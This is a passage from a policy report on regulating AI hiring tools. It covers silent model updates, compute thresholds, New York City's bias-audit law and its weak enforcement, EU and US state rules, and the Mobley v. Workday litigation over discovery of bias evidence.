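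None of the later studies in the table gave those same applications to the models of 2026, so they cannot show whether models have become less biased. A regulator therefore cannot conclude that name bias has disappeared, but also should not cite the 2024 results as evidence about a tool on sale today.

A change of test can make a model seem to have improved or worsened. When METR moved to its larger set of tasks, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR had run the same models on both sets, so it could tell that neither shift reflected a change in the model.

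Researchers can also measure bias by comparing outcomes across groups. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names from about 10,000 real applications and calculated impact ratios. For nine general-purpose models, the lowest ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. Names cannot explain those gaps. The models may have reacted to other clues in the résumés, or the groups may have differed in qualifications. A name-swap test would have missed these gaps, so an auditor needs both measures.

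The authors work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own product scored 0.957 in the same comparison, which is a reason to repeat the comparison independently. Their paper also says the Texas study found insignificant differences, but that study reports moderate ones. A regulator who relied on the paper's summary would have been misinformed about what the Texas study found.

### Silent updates and retired models

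A silent update is a change that a supplier makes to a tool without telling its customers. A developer might change a model but keep its name, or a vendor might switch to another developer's model or edit the instructions it gives the model. If a researcher repeats a test a month later and gets a different answer, the first result could have been a mistake, due to chance, or correct for a version that has since been replaced.

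Developers also retire old models. Anthropic has withdrawn Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can no longer repeat the part of the Texas study that used them. They can still repeat the part that used Mistral 7B, because anyone can download and keep its weights. Anyone can also download and keep the four models Roy and colleagues tested, so those results will be easier to check in later years, though few employers may use those exact models. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for its January update, partly because some were no longer available.

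Updates cause particular trouble for yearly audits, such as those New York requires. Suppose the logistics company's vendor changes models on 1 July, and 100 men and 100 women apply in each half of the year.

| Period | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June, old model | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| July to December, new model | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
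| Whole year | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.80 |

The yearly figure meets the four-fifths threshold, but the model still in use falls well short of it. An auditor could discover this only if the company had recorded which model scored each applicant. An audit in June would be worse, because the company could keep citing a ratio of 0.90 until the following summer.

One remedy is to keep a fixed set of test résumés and run it again after every change. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that the computing for 1,000 résumé evaluations cost between $0.80 and $21, depending on the model. Most of the expense is in writing good test résumés and having experts check them, which an employer would not have to repeat each time. The employer does have to know about each change, so its contract with the vendor would need to require notice of updates.

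### A computing threshold overtaken by progress

Some rules depend on a technical fact that can become outdated even faster than a study. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion trillion calculations. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can count the operations before anyone knows what the model can do, and because more computing power has generally produced more capable models.

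Developers have since learned to get more from each calculation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high.

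Those models may still be covered by the law. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. If Kaplan's totals include all of this, the law's definition misses some of the models it was meant to cover. If they leave out the computing that went into an earlier model, some could still be above the law's threshold. Anthropic knows which is true, but outsiders have only estimates that Kaplan considers unreliable.

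The definition is also only part of the law. A developer with one model above the threshold still has legal duties, and from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Replacing the threshold would not be simple. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks this is a much better guide than computing power, because efficiency gains explain so much of the recent acceleration. Kaplan objects that the measure leaves out what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, and that developers could game it. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) expects any rule that depends on a single technical variable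 to be incomplete.

### Why institutions may have more time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society adopts AI much more slowly than AI capabilities grow. Organisations have to redesign jobs, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and new models do not make those steps much faster. If so, regulators can watch how people use AI and respond to the harms that appear, without trying to keep pace with each release.

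Naam's comparison supports part of this, since even AI companies get less from their models in daily work than the benchmarks suggest. However, Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by early 2026. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Roy and colleagues cite, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier. These figures include light use, so they do not refute the claim that deeper changes take years.

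The argument is most convincing for hiring uses that few employers have tried, such as letting AI agents run a whole recruitment process. It is weaker for résumé screening. The logistics company took time to choose its tool, but the model behind that tool can change overnight without the company deciding anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits with rules about outcomes, which age more slowly than rules about technology. The four-fifths rule dates from 1978, and an employer can apply it to a tool built in 2026 because the calculation requires only the number of people who applied and the number who advanced. The main threat to the rule now is the Justice Department's legal opinion. SB 53's computing threshold, a rule about technology, was in doubt about 14 months after the governor signed the bill.

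An outcome rule still needs fresh measurements, and regulators learn of a problem only after a tool has rejected people. They can shorten that delay by requiring that tools be tested with a set method before use, since a method also stays useful after its results are out of date. Roy and colleagues built their résumés with the approach Castleman and colleagues had published earlier that year, and applied it to other models and jobs. Xavier proposes that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months, checking for model updates each time. He has not tested the idea, and an agency that took 20 months to go from a vote to enforcement would need a simpler procedure for revising its rules than the one it used to write them.

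## New York City's hiring audit law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some hiring tools measured for bias every year. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to make companies commission independent bias audits of commercial AI tools. Since then, researchers have collected the published audits, and state auditors have examined the city's enforcement.

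### What the law requires

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the duties of employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city.

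According to the department's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies if the job is at a New York office, even part time, or is remote but attached to one. It covers software used for early screening as well as the final choice, but not software that searches for people who haven't applied.

Vendors have no duties under the law, because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The logistics company would need an audit of a tool it did not build and cannot inspect. The vendor could commission the audit, but the logistics company would still be responsible for making sure one existed.

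The notice to candidates must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, overstates this rule as a right for candidates to "opt out" of the tool.

### What the audit measures

If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

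The median may be far from the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the women's selection rate is 0.06 and the men's is 0.14, a ratio of 0.43. The auditor would not have to report that figure. Auditors also do not have to look for discrimination by age or disability, or check whether high scorers do the job better.

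The law also sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In one of the department's worked examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian applicants 0.65. Asian women score above the median at a third of the rate of Hispanic men. An employer that published these figures would meet the audit requirement and could keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

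An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's other main example, 17 of roughly 2,570 applicants are Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio of 0.79 is the only one below 0.8, and the auditor could have omitted it. Omitting it is statistically defensible, because selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But two employees of Eticas, a company that sells these audits, object in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) that the exclusion removes groups the law is supposed to protect.

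### How comments shaped the definition

The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department had to define that phrase. It published draft rules in September 2022 and a second version in December, and held a public hearing on each.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 comments from the last round. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven developers of hiring systems, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Labour organisations were poorly represented. Vendors and platforms considered the rules too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not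 neutral.

The test stayed. Under the final rule, the law applies if an employer does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

One change to the draft rules went against industry. An earlier draft covered only tools whose techniques were refined through cross-validation or separate training and testing data, which are ways to check a model on data it has not seen. Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law* explains that the department dropped this condition, which brought more tools within the law.

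The department's page of comments, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, also includes an objection from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. The group warned that the 10-day notice would prolong staff shortages. The department kept the notice period, and NYU Langone later published an audit.

Holistic AI, which later conducted many of the audits, raised the problem of small samples, and the final rule added the 2% exclusion. Another commenter argued that auditors needed rules of their own, as financial auditors have. The rule bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the department does not approve or license them.

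### Employers decide whether the law applies

Two employers can buy the same tool and have different duties under the law. At the logistics company, the score alone decides who gets an interview, so the law would apply if the job were in New York. Suppose a rival gives the same score 30% of the weight, and a recruiter's rating and a skills test 35% each. The law would not apply to the rival, because the score is not the heaviest factor. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the department would have to investigate to learn them.

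In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying with the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the results and contacted employers.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
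| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Most of the sample came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures show little about employers such as warehouses and restaurants.

A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use a hiring tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided its tool was exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish its audit. It might have sent its notices by email, or posted its documents where the students did not find them. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many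 employers the law covers.

Of the 26 employers that responded, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which the researchers had no way to check. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

Employers also have a financial reason not to post their audits. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that continued all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case that relied on a low published ratio could cost far more. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

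The published results are consistent with this kind of selection. Only nine of 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withhold bad results but could not prove it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the study began, but it may have stopped using the tool.

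### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The department had no public collection of audits, and some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

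The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The difference between the two figures does not measure non-compliance, because the law does not cover all such software and not all of the companies hire in New York.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine in 386 that Wright and colleagues found, because they counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit that covers every category has 23 ratios, so if low ratios occurred at random at the earlier rate, about four in ten such audits would contain at least one. The later study also had a larger sample.

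The audits were often hard to interpret, even for a careful reader. The researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool in 62% of audits, or find the date of first use, which the rule requires, in 86%. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition because it compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. The auditors had used a different group for the comparison.

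An auditor may combine records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. Pooling can hide adverse impact in a particular job, as it did at pymetrics. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits seemed to share some results.

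Auditors may also use test data if there are too few real records, and they did so in 16% of reports. The department set no standards for test data because it wanted good practice to develop. One auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, which tends to give every group a similar selection rate, whatever the real tool would do. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

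Real records can be unrepresentative too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that the law does not say where or when the data must come from, and they suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York. The company under audit also supplies the data. They suggest that regulators pick a small share of audits at random and rerun the tool with the developer and auditor present.

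Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or related services. One auditor said it would be easy to choose rows of data that gave "stellar results", but that the auditor's firm would not do so. Several said they had trouble getting data from vendors, who cited proprietary systems, sensitive records or non-disclosure agreements. One called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Cen and Alur note that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide what access to seek, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law does not, however, give auditors the power to demand a vendor's records.

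### Applicants of unknown sex or race

The most common problem was that the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants the tool had assessed, which happened in 83% of the audits. Auditors must publish the number of these applicants but leave them out of the impact ratios.

Suppose 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women advance. Their selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the impact ratio is 0.84. A further 200 applicants did not state their sex, and 40 of them advanced. The true ratio depends on who they were:

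| The 200 applicants | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 250 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 0.84 |
| Half men, half women, with equal success | 270 of 600 | 230 of 600 | 0.85 |
| All women | 250 of 500 | 250 of 700 | 0.71 |
| All men | 290 of 700 | 210 of 500 | 0.99 |

The published figure could therefore be close to the truth, or it could hide a ratio well below four-fifths.

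A reader of a real audit would know even less, because the auditor does not have to publish how many of the 200 advanced. If all 200 were women and none advanced, the ratio would be 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This test is deliberately extreme because it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28%.

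They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of applicants with missing data. In the example, 20% of these applicants advanced, compared with 46% of the others. That difference would give an auditor a reason to ask why the applicants with missing data did so badly, though it would not reveal who they were.

The department does not let auditors guess missing demographic data. Some people Groves and colleagues interviewed said others still did this, often by inferring sex or race from names. One client with no data on sex had assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female.

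### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that, according to the state audit, complaint records were incomplete and the department had not investigated why it received so few complaints. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and conducted the HireVue ones that appeared to share results.

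This may be partly because the department's guidance asks for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice would rarely know.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The review covered only companies that had published something, so it could not show what was happening at employers that had published nothing.

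According to DLA Piper, the department judged possible violations without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, even though this technical help was available.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

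It refused to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. The promised improvements should therefore help with employers that publish flawed audits or attract complaints, but they will do much less about employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt and disclose nothing.

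DLA Piper advised employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement. In August, City & State (2026) reported on a separate state audit, which covered government systems rather than private hiring. The audit found a similar dependence on self-reporting, as the city relied on its own agencies to report which AI tools they used.

Federal changes in 2026 could also affect the law. The city's rule takes its race and sex categories from the annual workforce report that the EEOC proposed to end in July, so the city may need to write its own list. The impact ratio should be unaffected, because the rule contains the formula. If federal agencies stop pursuing adverse impact cases, employers may have less to fear from publishing a low ratio.

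### Why the law fell short

The city could have avoided several of these problems without knowing more about AI, by requiring employers to file audits in a public register, report results for each job and use their real cut-offs. Leaving out a pass mark was another drafting choice, although a strict pass mark would have produced false alarms for small groups.

The law's definition made the information gap over who is covered much wider, because an employer's duties depend on how much weight it gives a score, which outsiders cannot see. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns information about job seekers into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use. A regulator could often tell from the vendor's product description whether a system does this.

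The information gap contributed most directly to the auditors' trouble with vendors. The vendors had data the auditors needed, and the law did not require the vendors to provide it. The city's limited jurisdiction made this hard to fix. Missing demographic data is a different problem, because the vendor and employer may not have it either. Better forms might persuade more applicants to answer demographic questions, but some will always decline.

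The misrouted calls were an administrative failure unrelated to AI. The review of the 32 companies is harder to classify. Reading a bias audit takes some expertise, but the Comptroller's auditors found many more potential problems at the same companies. A shortage of money could explain why the department did not search for hidden tools, but it explains less well why the department did not ask another city office for help. The department's refusal to study why complaints were so rare suggests a lack of will as well.

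### The case for the law

One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to a "first pancake", which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Most of the auditors they spoke to supported the law's aims even though they thought it worked poorly.

The law also produced the first public data of its kind. Gerchick and colleagues could identify random test data, repeated results and missing applicants because employers had to publish their audits. They released the combined results and their code, so other researchers can check the findings and add later audits. Lawmakers elsewhere can see which requirements failed before they write their own laws.

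Some of the law's benefits may occur inside companies. One auditor described clients who first denied that their system could be biased, then despaired, and finally accepted the results. Another auditor's client collected no data on ethnicity or gender and believed this made bias impossible. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change hiring by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all.

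Some employers say they have stopped using automated hiring tools in New York. It is unknown whether applicants are better off, because the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for the recruiters who now make the decisions.

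## Laws, lawsuits and agreements that force information out

Local Law 144 gave New York's auditors no right to a vendor's records. Other laws place duties on vendors and developers directly, and a court can order a company to hand over documents it would not publish. Researchers and employees have also made information public, sometimes without the company's permission.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk". The vendor must keep a technical file on how the tool works, its main design choices, the origin of any training data and test results, including those for discriminatory effects. National authorities can demand the file. The employer gets a shorter document, the instructions for use, which covers the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The employer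 must tell applicants that it uses the tool.

In the logistics company's case, the vendor's instruction to look for "steady career progression" would probably belong in the technical file. The employer has no right to see that file, so it might never learn of the instruction. An outside body might not read the file either, because vendors of hiring tools certify their own compliance.

Under the Act, unlike New York's law, an employer could not escape the rules by giving the score only 30% of the weight. A vendor can argue that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it performs only a minor task, but this exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their careers is profiling.

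Sharma and Molamohammadi include impact assessments among the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. In hiring, only public bodies and companies that provide public services have this duty, so the logistics company would not have to write an assessment.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Bommasani and colleagues gave 2 August 2026 as the start date, but EU lawmakers have since postponed the duties for hiring systems to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. A tool on the market before that date will be exempt until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. The duties have therefore produced little evidence about hiring.

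The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. This includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and the kinds of data used to train it. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content and keep more detailed documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

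A hiring vendor can now ask a developer for facts it previously had to guess. But the developer does not have to test its model on résumés, so the vendor may learn what the model is for without learning whether it scores women fairly. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence do not have to produce either set of documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A vendor that builds on such a model may get only what the developer chose to publish.

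| Law | Who must inform whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, hiring systems | Vendor informs employers and authorities; employer informs applicants | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer informs companies that build on its model, the AI Office and the public | In force |
| Colorado's AI law | Developer or vendor informs employer; employer informs applicants | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
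| California's employment rules | Employer keeps records that investigators and courts can demand | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of the most advanced models informs the public and the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### Colorado and California

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, would have required employers to write impact assessments. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, companies would also have had to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering a discriminatory outcome. Legislators delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect.

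The replacement, SB 26-189, which the attorney general enforces, requires developers to give employers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and limitations. Employers must tell applicants that they use the system. If they reject someone, they must explain the system's role and offer a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. An applicant may therefore learn more about her own rejection than under New York's law. But employers no longer have to produce an impact assessment, so the new law mostly moves existing information from one party to another.

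California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, including the data that went into a decision and the result. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct past rejections, provided the employer had saved enough about the tool's settings.

Under California's employment discrimination rules, whether an employer tested its automated tool for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, as are how recent and thorough the tests were and how the employer responded. The rules don't require testing, but an employer that never checked its tool may find its use harder to defend. The state's Civil Rights Department can investigate complaints, but employers file nothing publicly, so outsiders have no equivalent of the bias audits that employers post in New York. From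 January 2027, separate rules from California's privacy regulator will let many applicants ask how an automated system reached a decision about them.

SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and very large financial losses, so a model could mark down every job applicant with a career break without the developer having to report it.

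### Liability for unequal results

A case under US adverse-impact law can begin with a tool's effects rather than its design. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These rules excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this principle into Title VII in 1991.

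Under Title VII's test, the claimant normally has to identify a particular practice before the employer has to justify it, unless the parts of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis. A rejected applicant might therefore challenge a parser, a ranking model and a cut-off together, without having to find out which of them caused the problem.

She would still need data on other people. Public statistics can be enough when the rule is simple. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the rule was Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. National figures showed that this would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men, and the Supreme Court accepted those figures without records of who had applied. But no public statistics show how men and women would score on the logistics company's tool.

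To calculate the impact ratio there, the applicant would need the results and sex of all 200 people who applied. The employer has the results but usually doesn't have to share them until a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. To get that far, she must persuade a judge, without that data, that her claim is plausible. The process also fails if the employer never recorded applicants' sex or race.

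### The federal retreat

The EEOC can help with this problem because it can demand an employer's records while investigating a complaint. But in April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing liability for disparate impact. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion against the Uniform Guidelines in June 2026.

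Applicants can still sue, but without an EEOC investigation they have to find the evidence themselves. The change also affects cases already in court. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC had backed Derek Mobley, the job seeker suing the software company Workday.

The administration can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) to support its argument that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, because it had not shown strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

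Critics reply that Title VII does not require equal results, since an employer can defend a practice the job requires. They also argue that a president cannot repeal a standard Congress enacted. The government's worry is strongest when an employer treats the four-fifths rule as a quota and weaker when the employer has good evidence that its tool predicts performance, although gathering that evidence costs money.

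The retreat could also make the information gap more important. A claimant who has to prove intent needs evidence of what the vendor's staff knew and why they designed the tool as they did, which is much harder to obtain than selection rates.

### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied more than 100 times to employers that screened candidates with Workday's AI and was rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs say raises the question of whether a person reviewed the applications.

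Those rejections alone prove little. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. Real chances vary a great deal with the applicant and the job, and some of the millions of applicants will have very long runs of rejections by luck, so the plaintiffs need to compare how different groups of applicants fared.

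The case is unusual because Mobley sued the vendor, not the employers. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue. If the agent theory succeeds, a vendor that knows how its tool works could be liable for the results along with an employer that doesn't.

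In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. More than 15,000 have joined. She found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, published by Mealey's, quotes her reasoning that statistics could prove the overall effect of such a policy even if it affected some workplaces more than others.

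The plaintiffs have since won several rulings. In June 2026, Lin let discrimination claims under California law proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

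### What Workday has had to disclose

Obtaining evidence has been harder. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on three kinds of records. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the order from the perspective of a firm that advises employers.

The plaintiffs wanted Workday's bias tests. Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, protected the tests' data, code and results. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and Workday had not sent the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler disagreed. Workday can therefore keep the results from the people suing it while telling the public that it rigorously tests its products to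 confirm that they do not harm protected groups, as its spokesperson did in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

The privilege has limits. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, stresses in *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* that the privilege covered the lawyers' choices about what to test and how, not raw applicant data. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. A company could lose the privilege if it used favourable results to defend itself in court.

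Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep tests done for legal advice separate from tests that a regulator requires, because the required tests are much less likely to be privileged. A company that does this could publish a narrow mandatory audit and keep a more thorough one secret. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying which tests a vendor must run and requiring it to file the results, since the vendor could not easily claim that it ran those tests only to get legal advice.

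The plaintiffs also asked for the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. The court found that Workday lacked the necessary control over these records, which CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes to a clause in Workday's contract stating that the customer owns its data. Yet some customers that received subpoenas told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

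The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. These include the annual race and sex reports that the EEOC has proposed to end. The reports could suggest that Workday knew of a possible disparity, but they cannot show how the tools scored applicants because they cover only the people Workday employs. In June 2026, Lin called Beeler's decision "well-reasoned" and left the privilege ruling in place.

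The plaintiffs' lawyers contributed to the delay, as did secrecy. A right to information does little to help claimants if their lawyers lack the time, money or will to use it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the lawyers had received a customer list in October 2025 but had issued no subpoenas to outside companies by mid-January. They also appeared not to have downloaded some of the documents for months. Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

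### The fight over the group claims

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the wider case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that the proposed classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The disputed features came from two companies, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

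Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people in the age collective. This may be correct, but an applicant can't check it without records from the employer or Workday.

Workday also reports that the data from discovery do not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Even a claimant who can skip the question of how a model works needs outcome data that include age to calculate an impact ratio for older applicants.

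Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe in their own statements the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This shows that a rejection cannot be blamed on the AI just because the employer used Workday. But it is weak evidence about whether the features made rejection more likely, because people join a lawsuit like this after being turned down. A useful comparison would also include successful applicants.

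Better records could settle much of this. Suppose older applicants at one employer advanced at 0.90 times the rate of younger ones before the employer switched on a feature, and at 0.70 times the rate afterwards. If the jobs, applicants and recruiters had stayed much the same, the feature would be the likely cause, even if nobody could explain individual scores. The most valuable things further disclosure could reveal are the dates, settings, ages and outcomes needed for this comparison.

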